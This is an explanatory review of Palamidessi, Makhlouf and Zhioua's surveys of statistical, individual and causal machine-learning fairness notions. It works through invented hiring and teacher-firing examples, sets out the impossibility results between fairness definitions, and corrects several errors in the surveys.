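# Catuscia Palamidessi's work on machine learning fairness notions, including causal fairness

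## The authors, their surveys and the statistical definitions of fairness

Catuscia Palamidessi is a computer scientist at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. With Karima Makhlouf and Sami Zhioua, she has written a set of surveys on fairness in machine learning, a field which studies whether programs trained on past data treat people justly when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at college. Researchers have proposed many fairness notions, which are mathematical conditions that a decision system must meet to count as fair. The same set of decisions can meet some of these conditions and break others, so an auditor has to choose among them. The three authors try to identify which notion suits which kind of case. Their first survey tabulates 23 notions and deals mainly with statistical ones, which compare rates between groups. The second deals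 with causal notions, which concern whether a trait such as gender or race caused the decision.

Palamidessi's earlier work was mostly on concurrency theory (the mathematics of programs that run side by side and interact) and then on privacy. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), she took her doctorate at Pisa in 1988, held professorships in Genoa and at Pennsylvania State University, and has been a research director at Inria since 2002. HYPATIA, her Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, ran from October 2019 to September 2024 and was also a privacy project. *Enhanced data protection security with statistical data collection*, the project's entry on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes a plan to add controlled noise to each person's data and still recover useful statistics. That objective does not mention fairness, but the final report on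 CORDIS, *Privacy and Utility Allied*, lists among the results a study of how one such privacy technique interacts with various fairness notions. The grant supported Palamidessi's part in the first survey. According to the Académie des sciences' prize booklet (2022), she received the 2022 Grand Prize that Inria awards with the French Academy of Sciences.

Makhlouf is the first author of both surveys. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi released the first, *Machine learning fairness notions*, as a preprint in June 2020, when Makhlouf was at the Université du Québec à Montréal and Zhioua was at the Higher Colleges of Technology in Dubai. In 2021 the full survey appeared under the same title in *Information Processing and Management*, volume 58, issue 5, and a ten-page version, *On the Applicability of Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, appeared in *SIGKDD Explorations*, volume 23, issue 1. The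 causal survey was first released as a preprint in October 2020, titled *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. It was revised until June 2022 and appeared in the *Journal of Logical and Algebraic Methods in Programming* in 2024 as *When causality meets fairness*. The three also wrote *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* with Guilherme Alves, Fabien Bernier and Miguel Couceiro, and by then all three had Inria addresses and HYPATIA funding.

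Surveys of fairness notions already existed in 2020. Indrė Žliobaitė's *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) collected measures of discrimination and compared how they behave. Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin, in *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), applied about twenty definitions to a single data set of German loan applicants. Shira Mitchell and colleagues, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, described the choices and assumptions behind the definitions. These surveys explain what the notions mean, but their readers still have to choose one. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore asked which notion is "most suited to a given real-world scenario" and why. They list the features of a case that bear on fairness (such as whether its recorded outcomes are trustworthy), study how each notion behaves, and match features to notions in a decision diagram.

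### Twelve job applicants

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate many of their definitions with a small invented table of five women and seven men who apply for a job. The table lists each person's education level, job experience, age and marital status. Gender is the sensitive attribute A, the trait on which one suspects discrimination. A is 0 for women, the protected group, and 1 for men. The label Y is the recorded outcome, 1 for hired and 0 for rejected. The system gives each applicant a score S between 0 and 1 and accepts those who score at least 0.5; this decision is the prediction Ŷ.

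Comparing labels with predictions sorts the applicants into the four cells of a confusion matrix. The system accepts true positives, who have a positive label, and false positives, who have a negative one. It rejects false negatives, who have a positive label, and true negatives, who have a negative one. The women include one true positive, one false positive, two false negatives and one true negative. The men include three true positives, one false positive, two false negatives and one true negative. Every rate below is a fraction calculated from these counts.

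| Quantity | Meaning | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group with a positive label | 3/5 | 5/7 |
| Acceptance rate | share of the group that the system accepts | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| True positive rate (recall) | accepted share of those with a positive label | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate | accepted share of those with a negative label | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | share of the accepted with a positive label | 1/2 | 3/4 |
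| Negative predictive value | share of the rejected with a negative label | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Overall accuracy | share for whom prediction and label agree | 2/5 | 4/7 |

(Accuracy matches the acceptance rate by coincidence, because each group has exactly as many true negatives as false positives.) The true and false positive rates measure how often the system accepts people with a given label. The predictive values measure how often people who receive a given decision have the matching label. Much of the difference between the fairness notions comes from whether they start from the label or the decision.

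Fairness through unawareness is the popular idea of omitting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the training data. The authors leave it off their list of fairness notions because it gives no way to tell from a set of predictions whether they are fair. It also works badly, because a home address or a college can be so closely tied to race that the system can infer race from it.

### Group notions

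Most of the notions compare groups. Makhlouf and colleagues sort nearly all of the statistical ones into three families, taken from Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2019). **Independence** requires that the prediction have no statistical relation to the sensitive attribute (Ŷ ⊥ A). **Separation** requires this among people with the same label (Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y). **Sufficiency** requires that the label have no statistical relation to the attribute among people with the same prediction or score (Y ⊥ A ∣ Ŷ or Y ⊥ A ∣ S).

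For yes-or-no decisions independence is the same thing as *statistical parity*, or equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=1)

The twelve applicants fail statistical parity, with selection rates of 2/5 and 4/7. The formula doesn't use the label, which is an advantage if nobody trusts the labels. But an employer can also satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random, which keeps the selection rates equal while building up a poor track record for the women. The authors, following the legal literature, call this masking, and they find statistical parity particularly vulnerable to it.

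*Conditional statistical parity* compares only people who are alike on some explaining variables E, meaning variables linked to the sensitive attribute whose effect on the decision one accepts as legitimate:

P(Ŷ=1 ∣ E=e, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ E=e, A=1) for every value e

Let E be education and experience. Two women and two men have education level 8 and experience 2, and the system accepts both men but only one of the women. One woman and one man have education level 12 and experience 8, and it accepts both. The authors compare these two groups and conclude that the condition fails. They leave out a third match in their table, between Female 4 and Male 1, who both have education level 11 and experience 3. The system accepts only the man, so the condition fails in two of the three comparisons. Whoever chooses E has a lot of influence over the result, and the authors want domain experts or lawyers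 to choose it.

Separation, for yes-or-no decisions, is *equalized odds*:

P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=1) for y = 0 and y = 1

Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must then be equal. Two weaker notions each require only one of these equalities. *Equal opportunity* (the case y=1) requires equal true positive rates, and the applicant example fails it, with rates of 1/3 and 3/5. *Predictive equality* (the case y=0) requires equal false positive rates, and the example satisfies it, with a rate of 1/2 for each group. Either notion can hold while the other rate differs greatly between groups. In another invented table, the system accepts one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so equal opportunity holds, but it also accepts 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman.

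Some people are dissatisfied even with the full equalized odds condition, because it can hold while a gap between groups persists. Suppose 20 men apply for a job, 16 of them qualified, and 20 women, 2 of them qualified. An employer with nine places who hires eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women satisfies equalized odds, since half of the qualified people in each group get a job and no unqualified person does. If well-paid parents can buy better schooling for their children, the gap between the groups stays the same or grows. The authors say it is controversial whether this counts against equalized odds, because detecting unfairness and remedying it are different problems. That seems right, though an auditor who reports only that equalized odds holds leaves out the gap.

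The *balance* notions apply the idea behind separation to scores. Balance for the positive class holds when people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups:

E[S ∣ Y=1, A=0] = E[S ∣ Y=1, A=1]

Balance for the negative class is the same condition with Y=0. Among the twelve, the averages for positive labels are 0.30 for women and 0.50 for men, and those for negative labels are 0.35 for women and 0.30 for men, so both conditions fail. The authors write that no earlier work had reported the two together as a separate notion, so they defined the combination "for completeness" and named it *overall balance*. However, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had already asked for both at once, along with calibration, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017), from which the survey takes both balance conditions.

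Sufficiency reverses the conditioning. For yes-or-no decisions the strict form is *conditional use accuracy equality*, under which both predictive values are equal across groups. The better-known half of it is *predictive parity*, equal precision:

P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=0) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=1)

Here an acceptance carries the same information about a woman as about a man. Among the applicants it does not: half of the accepted women have a positive label, against three quarters of the accepted men. The authors noticed that equalized odds and equal opportunity each had a mirror image in this family, got by swapping Y and Ŷ, while predictive equality had none. They supplied it under the name *negative predictive parity*, the same condition among the rejected:

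P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=0, A=0) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=0, A=1)

The twelve applicants pass this one, since two thirds of the rejected women and two thirds of the rejected men have a positive label.

The same decisions therefore pass predictive equality and negative predictive parity, but fail statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. They also pass *treatment equality*, a notion outside the three families that requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group (here two to one). An employer who wanted to look fair could cite only the tests passed, and a rejected applicant only those failed, without either making an arithmetic mistake. The passes are fragile, though. The equal false positive rates are based on only two women and two men, and changing the decision on any one of them would make the rates unequal.

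*Calibration* is the form that sufficiency takes for scores:

P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=1) for every score s

Two people rarely share an exact score, so in practice analysts group scores into intervals. The twelve applicants' scores fail calibration at 0.1, where the only woman has a positive label but only one of the two men does. A stricter version, *well-calibration*, also requires the common probability to equal the score s, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 have a positive label.

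Calibration, unlike predictive parity, does not depend on the threshold. This would matter to a lender who adjusts the threshold with the economy. The authors illustrate the difference with a table of eight women and eight men. At a threshold of 0.6, precision is 3/5 in both groups, so predictive parity holds. At 0.75, with the same people and scores, precision is 2/3 for women and 1 for men, so predictive parity fails. Calibration fails in that table at every threshold, because the scores of 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to different probabilities for women and men.

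### Individual notions

A system can meet all of these conditions and still treat a particular person absurdly. In one of the authors' examples, the confusion matrices for five women and five men are identical, so every group measure above that uses only labels and decisions is equal for both groups. Yet the system rejects Female 4, who has education level 12 and experience 8, while accepting two women with education level 8 and experience 2. Group averages don't reveal this, so individual notions of fairness compare people instead.

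The simplest of them is *causal discrimination*, which despite its name involves no causal reasoning. It requires that two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute get the same prediction. Among the twelve applicants, Female 2 and Male 4 are such a pair. Both are 26 and married, with education level 8 and experience 2, but he is accepted with a score of 0.5 and she is rejected with 0.1. Such pairs are rare in most real data, so Verma and Rubin generated a copy of each of their loan applicants with the opposite gender and counted how often the prediction changed.

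*Fairness through awareness*, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' paper of that name (2012), extends the idea from identical people to similar ones. Write v for a person's attributes, M(v) for the probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for that person, d for a distance between people and D for a distance between sets of probabilities. The condition, for every pair of people i and j, is:

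D(M(vᵢ), M(vⱼ)) ≤ d(vᵢ, vⱼ)

In words, the system may treat two people differently only as far as they are different. Makhlouf and colleagues test this on six applicants. Their d averages the differences in education and experience, each scaled by the largest difference in the data. Their D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two probability distributions are. Statistical parity and equalized odds both hold for the six applicants. Yet Male 1 is at a disadvantage, with a score of 0.2, while Female 3, who has the same education and experience, scores 0.9. For this pair, d is 0 and D is about 0.54. Makhlouf and colleagues list D as 0.1, which does not follow from those scores, but any D above 0 is a violation when d is 0.

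The distance d is difficult to define. Someone has to decide how many years of work experience equal a master's degree, and that decision is itself a judgement about fairness. The authors consider the notion unsuitable where no trustworthy distance is available, which must rule out many real cases.

### Equalized odds and overall accuracy

One of the formal statements in the survey is false. *Overall accuracy equality* holds when the system is right equally often in both groups:

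P(Ŷ=Y ∣ A=0) = P(Ŷ=Y ∣ A=1)

Makhlouf and colleagues state as a proposition that any system that satisfies equalized odds or conditional use accuracy equality also satisfies overall accuracy equality. They don't prove this, but they do prove that the converse fails, using a correct example in which the system is right about 5 of 8 women and 5 of 8 men but makes opposite kinds of mistakes for the two groups.

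Equalized odds holds between two groups of 100 people if, in both, the system accepts 90 per cent of those with a positive label and rejects 60 per cent of those with a negative one. If the base rate is 0.8 in the first group, the system is right about 72 of the 80 positives and 12 of the 20 negatives, an accuracy of 0.84. If the base rate is 0.2 in the second group, it is right about 18 of the 20 positives and 48 of the 80 negatives, an accuracy of 0.66.

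The reason is easy to see once accuracy is written out:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true negative rate

Equalized odds makes the two rates equal across groups, but the weights on them can still differ. The implication holds only if the base rates are equal, or if the system is equally good at recognising positives and negatives. The other half of the proposition fails in the same way, with acceptance rates as the weights and the two predictive values in place of the two rates. For example, if both groups have predictive values of 0.9 and 0.6 but their acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.2, their accuracies are again 0.84 and 0.66.

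The claim still appears in a revision of the preprint that is later than the 2021 journal publication and cites a web page dated 2022. The error does not affect *total fairness*, the survey's name for meeting independence, separation, sufficiency and treatment equality together, because total fairness includes equal acceptance rates, which make the weights equal. It matters for an auditor who has established only equalized odds, in groups with different base rates, and who relies on the proposition to skip the accuracy comparison. In the example above, that auditor would miss an accuracy gap of 18 percentage points.

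## Which statistical definitions conflict, and how the first survey says to choose

An auditor has to choose between notions because they generally cannot all be satisfied at once. When two groups have different base rates, as the women and men among the twelve applicants do, a system that satisfies one family of notions will generally violate the other two. Makhlouf and colleagues state three such results without proof, citing Mitchell and colleagues' summary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan had already explained all three in their textbook. In 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published proofs for versions of the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

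### The three conflicts

Here p is a group's base rate, TPR is its true positive rate and FPR is its false positive rate. We assume that both groups contain people with each label.

Independence and sufficiency conflict because a group's base rate is a weighted average over the people the system accepts and those it rejects:

p = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1) × acceptance rate + P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=0) × (1 − acceptance rate)

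Sufficiency makes the two probabilities equal across groups, and independence makes the acceptance rate equal too. Every term on the right is then the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal. Makhlouf and colleagues say both conditions can also hold when the predictor is unrelated to the label, but the derivation shows that even such a predictor can meet both only if the base rates are equal.

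For independence and separation, write out the acceptance rate instead:

acceptance rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Separation gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. If their acceptance rates are also equal, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

(TPR − FPR)(p_a − p_b) = 0

Either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case the system accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless. Palamidessi (2021), in *Addressing algorithmic fairness through metrics and explanations*, a summer-school lecture, presents this result and calls statistical parity "usually too strong". The lecture's example is a lender whose applicants' incomes differ between ethnic groups, and who must then lend to some people with insufficient income to satisfy parity. (The lender could also refuse some people who would repay, which is no better.)

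The conflict between separation and sufficiency is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of people with a positive label for each person with a negative one:

odds among the accepted = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

odds among the rejected = ((1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)) × p / (1 − p)

Sufficiency makes the odds equal across groups and separation makes the first factor equal, so p must be equal too. The argument fails only when a rate of 0 or 1 makes the odds zero or infinite regardless of p. It fails for both equations only if the system classifies everyone correctly or everyone incorrectly.

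Makhlouf and colleagues name equal base rates as the only exception to the strict conflict, but perfect prediction is also an exception. They mention a system without false positives only later, for the weaker pair of equalized odds and predictive parity. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, give equal base rates and perfect prediction as exceptions for the version with scores, which combines calibration with the two balance conditions.

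This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, answered that the program's predictions were equally precise for both groups. Both claims could be right, because when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes some false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across them.

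### What a weaker definition costs

An auditor can remove a conflict by asking for less. Statistical parity is incompatible with full sufficiency when base rates differ, but it is compatible with predictive parity, which concerns only the people the system accepts. Here is an example with 30 people in group a and 40 in group b:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9 | 12 |
| False positives | 6 | 8 |
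| False negatives | 3 | 12 |
| True negatives | 12 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both conditions hold although the base rates are far apart, so the difference has to appear among the people the system rejects. Of those, 20 per cent in group a have a positive label, compared with 60 per cent in group b. A report that gave only acceptance rates and precision would leave out this gap.

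Makhlouf and colleagues note that equal opportunity can likewise hold together with statistical parity, or with predictive parity, when base rates differ. There is a limit to this, which they don't mention. The share of a group who are true positives can be written in two ways:

TPR × p = precision × acceptance rate

If TPR, precision and the acceptance rate are all equal across groups, the base rate p must be equal too, unless there are no true positives. So a system can satisfy any two of equal opportunity, predictive parity and statistical parity, but not all three when base rates differ.

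Group notions can also conflict with individual ones. In another of the survey's invented tables, three women score 0.55, 0.58 and 0.80, and three men score 0.61, 0.65 and 0.81. Every pair of applicants satisfies fairness through awareness, because their chances never differ by more than the applicants do. But with a threshold of 0.6, the employer hires all three men and only one of the three women.

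Palamidessi's lecture also contains a theorem about compatible notions. If people with the same legitimate attributes have the same chance of a positive label in both groups, equalized odds is supposed to imply conditional statistical parity. As stated, this is false. Suppose repayment depends only on income. In each of two ethnic groups, half of the applicants with sufficient income are salaried and half are self-employed. A bank lends only to the salaried half in one group and only to the self-employed half in the other. It accepts half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so equalized odds holds. But two qualified applicants with the same income and type of work get opposite decisions if they belong to different groups, so conditional statistical parity fails. The theorem would be true if equalized odds held separately among people with the same legitimate attributes.

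### Privacy, accuracy and tests on data

In their survey of tensions, Alves and colleagues restate the three conflicts and repeat the false proposition about overall accuracy. Their main addition to the theory concerns differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's record would barely change what an algorithm learns. They argue that no learning algorithm can guarantee both differential privacy and equal opportunity unless it produces only trivial classifiers, which ignore their input. Rachel Cummings and colleagues had published this claim in 2019 with a flawed proof, and Sushant Agarwal had proved a related one.

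If a private algorithm can output a classifier on one data set, it can output the same classifier on any other. A non-trivial classifier must accept some kind of person in one group and reject some kind of person in the other. On a data set where only these people have positive labels, its true positive rate is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. The algorithm therefore has some chance of producing an unfair classifier on that data set, though the chance may be tiny. The theorem rules out a guarantee of fairness, but an algorithm could still be private and nearly always fair.

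In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) found a conflict even without a privacy requirement. For some data, no system that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than making the same decision about everyone. This can happen only when a person's recorded features leave the label uncertain, because otherwise a perfect predictor exists and automatically satisfies equal opportunity. In their small example, accepting everyone is right 65 per cent of the time. The most accurate system reaches about 69 per cent by rejecting one type of person in group 0, whose chance of a positive label is 45 per cent. To restore equal opportunity, it would also have to reject people in group 1, whose chances are all at least 75 per cent, and it would lose more accuracy than it had gained. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that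 the problem cannot arise if each group includes some people whose chance is above one half and some whose chance is below it. Many real data sets probably meet that condition. The journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), gives the exact conditions under which the two are compatible.

Alves and colleagues also review methods for reducing unfairness. They group them by whether they change the training data, the learning algorithm or the outputs, and add a fourth class for methods that combine these. They tried three methods on public data sets, alongside logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. One gave training examples new weights, another set a separate threshold for each group, and a hybrid averaged several models, each trained without some of the sensitive attributes.

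On crime data from 1,994 US communities, the ordinary model disadvantaged communities with many non-white residents on all the notions Alves and colleagues computed. Reweighting and separate thresholds improved equal opportunity but reduced accuracy. The hybrid kept the original accuracy and narrowed the gap in precision. On the records of 5,915 defendants from the COMPAS dispute, the ordinary model came close to predictive parity between Black and white defendants but failed statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. The researchers had trained this model themselves, which suggests that the pattern comes from the data more than from Northpointe's formula.

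On 1,000 German loan applicants, with age as the sensitive attribute, statistical parity nearly held while the gap in precision grew. Alves and colleagues call this an example of the conflict between independence and sufficiency, which isn't quite right because they also say that statistical parity and predictive parity can hold together. The result shows that the same model can look fair under one notion and unfair under another, even when the two are compatible.

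### Thirteen criteria and a diagram

Since an auditor has to choose, Makhlouf and colleagues list 13 features of a case that should guide the choice. Four concern the labels:

- whether there is a ground truth, such as a blood test, or only an earlier human decision;
- whether that earlier decision is reliable;
- whether base rates are equal;
- whether explaining variables account for some of the difference between groups.

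Another three criteria concern the consequences of mistakes: whether precision or recall matters more, whether false positives or false negatives matter more, and how serious a mistake is (a bad product recommendation matters less than a wrongful imprisonment). Another criterion is whether the threshold is fixed or changes with circumstances.

Three more concern likely bias. The auditor should consider masking, intersectionality (discrimination against a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman), and where bias could enter, from historical injustice to the use of a system for a purpose it was not designed for. The last two are legal: which type of discrimination claim is at issue, and whether a regulation or standard applies.

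The authors say that checking these criteria typically takes no expertise in the field concerned. This is hard to believe, because they also say that identifying sources of bias needs a deep understanding of the application and usually happens only after the system has produced its results. Their summary table of criteria and notions also has no column for base rates, which is odd because base rates determine whether two recommended notions can hold together. An auditor would do well to compute base rates first.

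The decision diagram turns the criteria into a series of questions. Rectangles mark a notion as recommended, triangles warn against it and circles forbid it. The user may safely apply any notion that does not appear along the path. The path to predictive parity runs as follows:

| Question | Answer on this path |
|---|---|
| Which type of legal claim is it? | Disparate impact |
| Is intersectionality or masking likely? | No |
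| Does the training data probably under-represent a group? | No |
| Does a regulation or standard apply? | No |
| Is there a ground truth or a reliable label? | Yes |
| Is historical or measurement bias likely? | No |
| Does precision or recall matter more? | Precision |
| Is the threshold fixed? | Yes |
| Are false positives or false negatives worse? | False positives |

An employer who uses a program to decide whom to dismiss could follow this path if the performance records are trustworthy. A positive prediction means dismissal, so a false positive is a good worker who loses a job. The authors warn against statistical parity in this case because it ignores a label they consider reliable. They forbid equal opportunity, which ignores false positives, and negative predictive parity, which concerns only people the system does not select. All the individual notions remain available.

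If intersectionality or masking is likely, the survey recommends individual notions, since group statistics are easier to game. If the label reflects historical or measurement bias, the text recommends statistical parity. The summary table agrees about historical bias but warns against statistical parity under measurement bias, which contradicts the text.

### Loans and child protection

The survey's advice on loans varies. In one passage, the authors say that recall matters in lending because approving as many deserving applicants as possible does more for fairness than making sure every borrower deserves the loan, though they add that the lender's own interest is the opposite. That points to equal opportunity. Elsewhere they recommend calibration, because a lender's threshold changes. When they discuss the diagram, they recommend predictive parity. A lender never sees whether rejected applicants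 would have repaid, so it cannot count false negatives or true negatives, and the authors conclude that it cannot use equal opportunity or equalized odds.

The choice should start with which outcomes are missing. A lender cannot measure recall without knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, and it can check calibration only for scores above the threshold. None of the survey's 13 criteria covers this problem directly. The survey recommends predictive parity for loans, but a user who gives the survey's own answers for loans, with recall and a moving threshold, leaves the path to predictive parity at the precision question. Predictive parity also does not measure what the survey treats as most important, since it can hold while the lender turns away many deserving people from one group. To find out whether this is happening, the lender would have to approve some applicants below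 the threshold, ideally at random.

The survey also contains two opposite judgements about programs that predict child maltreatment. Where the authors compare predictive parity with equal opportunity, they say these programs call for precision, because a positive prediction will put the child in a foster home. Where they discuss overall accuracy, they say a false positive does less damage than a false negative, because it leads only to a useless intervention, while a false negative leaves a child at risk. The conflict affects whether predictive parity is acceptable for these programs, since the authors rule it out in their table when false negatives are the main concern.

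The two passages assume different consequences of a high score. If it leads to a social worker's visit, missed cases are probably worse than false alarms, but if it leads to a child's removal from the family, a false alarm is a grave harm too. An auditor therefore needs to know what the agency does with a high score, which the term "child maltreatment prediction" doesn't specify.

Makhlouf and colleagues anticipate some of this, saying that the diagram can mislead people who read it too categorically and that the question about precision and recall is often hard to answer. They considered marking one branch as the default for unclear cases, but thought this would often lead to a poor choice. They see the diagram as a guide that should never override important facts of the case.

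### The legal criteria

The legal questions in the diagram come mainly from American law, which distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means a decision-maker used the sensitive attribute, directly or through a proxy. *Disparate impact* means a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages one group. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend causal notions for disparate treatment, because the plaintiff has to show that the attribute led to the decision. They allow statistical and individual notions for disparate impact. They call unequal error rates *disparate mistreatment*, and note that no legal framework supports this third notion.

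On standards, the survey states that guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission make it illegal for the probability of acceptance to differ by more than 20 per cent. The actual rule, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), uses a ratio. Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The survey gives the correct ratio later, as do Carey and Wu.

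The acceptance rates of the twelve job applicants pass a test based on their difference but fail one based on their ratio. The rates are 40 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men, so the difference of 17 percentage points is within a limit of 20, but the ratio of 0.7 is below four fifths. The two tests diverge further when few people succeed. For example, rates of 2 and 10 per cent differ by 8 points, but one is a fifth of the other.

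Failing the four-fifths test is also not illegal in itself. The guidelines make allowance for small numbers, which would certainly apply to twelve people, and an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is related to the job. That defence depends on whether the procedure predicts good work, so Makhlouf and colleagues go too far when they say that only the proportion of positive predictions matters where such standards exist.

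Federal enforcement of disparate-impact rules shrank sharply in 2025. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employers into statute in 1991, and none of these steps changed that, so workers could still bring such cases themselves at the start of 2026.

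## The causal definitions of fairness in the second survey

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, gives two reasons for using causality. The first is that disparate-treatment claims require proof of cause. The second is that a third variable can distort a comparison between groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and about 35 per cent of the women. Within departments the rates were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. When a gap reverses or disappears once the data are split into subgroups, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

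A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. A confounder influences both the sensitive attribute A and the decision. A mediator is a variable that A influences and that in turn influences the decision. Either can make the decision rates of two groups differ, but only the difference that comes through a mediator is an effect of A.

An intervention, written do(A=a), sets A to the same value for everyone. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into A. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to people who had one value of A if they had had another.

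### The fired teachers

The authors illustrate these terms with an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. People suspect it of penalising teachers whose pupils were already weak at the start of the year, so A is the initial level of the class. The school's neighbourhood is a confounder, since it influences both the level of the pupils and the firing decision. Half of the teachers work in high-income areas, where 80 per cent of classes are strong, and half in low-income areas, where 80 per cent are weak. The system fires teachers with these probabilities:

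| Neighbourhood | Strong class | Weak class |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 0.0675 | 0.25 |
| Low-income | 0.02 | 0.01 |

To get the firing rate that an auditor would observe, weight each neighbourhood by its share among teachers with that kind of class, P(C ∣ A):

strong class: 0.8 × 0.0675 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.058

weak class: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.058

Statistical parity therefore holds. (The authors print the weight as P(A ∣ C), which gives the same result here only because both variables are split evenly.) Under an intervention every teacher gets the same kind of class, so each neighbourhood counts for its share of all teachers, which is one half:

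do(strong class): 0.5 × 0.0675 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.044

do(weak class): 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.13

On average, a weak class roughly triples the risk of losing one's job. The whole increase comes from high-income areas. In low-income areas, a weak class halves the risk.

The survey also computes a counterfactual, the probability that a teacher who has a strong class would have lost their job with a weak one. Since 80% of these teachers work in high-income areas, the probability is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.202. This is higher than 0.13 because teachers with strong classes are more likely than teachers overall to work in high-income areas, where having a weak class more often leads to dismissal.

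### Nineteen notions

The authors examine 19 causal notions. (One gets this number by counting the total effect and the average treatment effect as one notion, since they are the same quantity in two notations, and likewise for the two versions of the effect on the treated.) They can be sorted by the question an auditor wants to answer:

| Question | Notions |
|---|---|
| How much does the attribute change decisions overall? | Total effect; effect on the treated; effect on the controls; conditional average effect |
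| How much of the effect travels along which path? | Natural direct effect; natural indirect effect; path-specific effect; counterfactual effects; non-discrimination criterion |
| Does the graph contain a forbidden kind of influence? | No unresolved discrimination; no proxy discrimination |
| Does the attribute still matter when other variables are held fixed? | Interventional fairness; justifiable fairness |
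| Would this person have got a different decision? | Individual treatment effect; counterfactual fairness; individual equalized counterfactual odds; individual direct discrimination |
| Why do error rates differ? | Counterfactual error rates |
| Does one group have to work harder for the same result? | Equality of effort |

In the formulas below, a₁ is the disadvantaged group and a₀ the privileged one. Ŷ(a₁) is the decision a person would get with A set to a₁. (The authors mostly write Y for the decision. They also code women as 1 and men as 0, the reverse of their first survey.) The total effect is

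TE = P(Ŷ(a₁)=1) − P(Ŷ(a₀)=1)

For the teachers, the difference is 0.13 − 0.044, or about 0.086. The three variants average the same difference over only the disadvantaged group, only the privileged group, or only people who share some other characteristic.

### The 24 applicants

To show that statistical parity can miss a bias, the authors invent 24 people who apply for jobs with either flexible or non-flexible hours:

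| Job type | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Non-flexible | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Women and men have equal overall hiring rates. Half of the 24 applicants applied for each type of job, so adjusting for job type gives women a rate of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = 1/2 and men a rate of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8. Makhlouf and colleagues call the difference of 1/8 the total effect and interpret it as a bias in favour of women.

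That reading would be correct if job type were a confounder, like the teachers' neighbourhood. But the type of job people apply for can't influence their gender. The survey itself says that women apply for flexible jobs "for family reasons", so gender influences job type, which makes job type a mediator. The total effect of gender on hiring therefore includes its effect through job choice. With no confounder, the total effect equals the difference in hiring rates, 5/12 − 5/12 = 0, so statistical parity measured it correctly.

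The 1/8 is a direct effect, meaning the advantage women have over men when both apply for the same jobs. Its size depends on the assumed mix of jobs. It is 1/8 with the mix of all 24 applicants, 1/6 with the men's mix and 1/12 with the women's. The survey also reports the last two figures, as the effects on the male and female applicants respectively.

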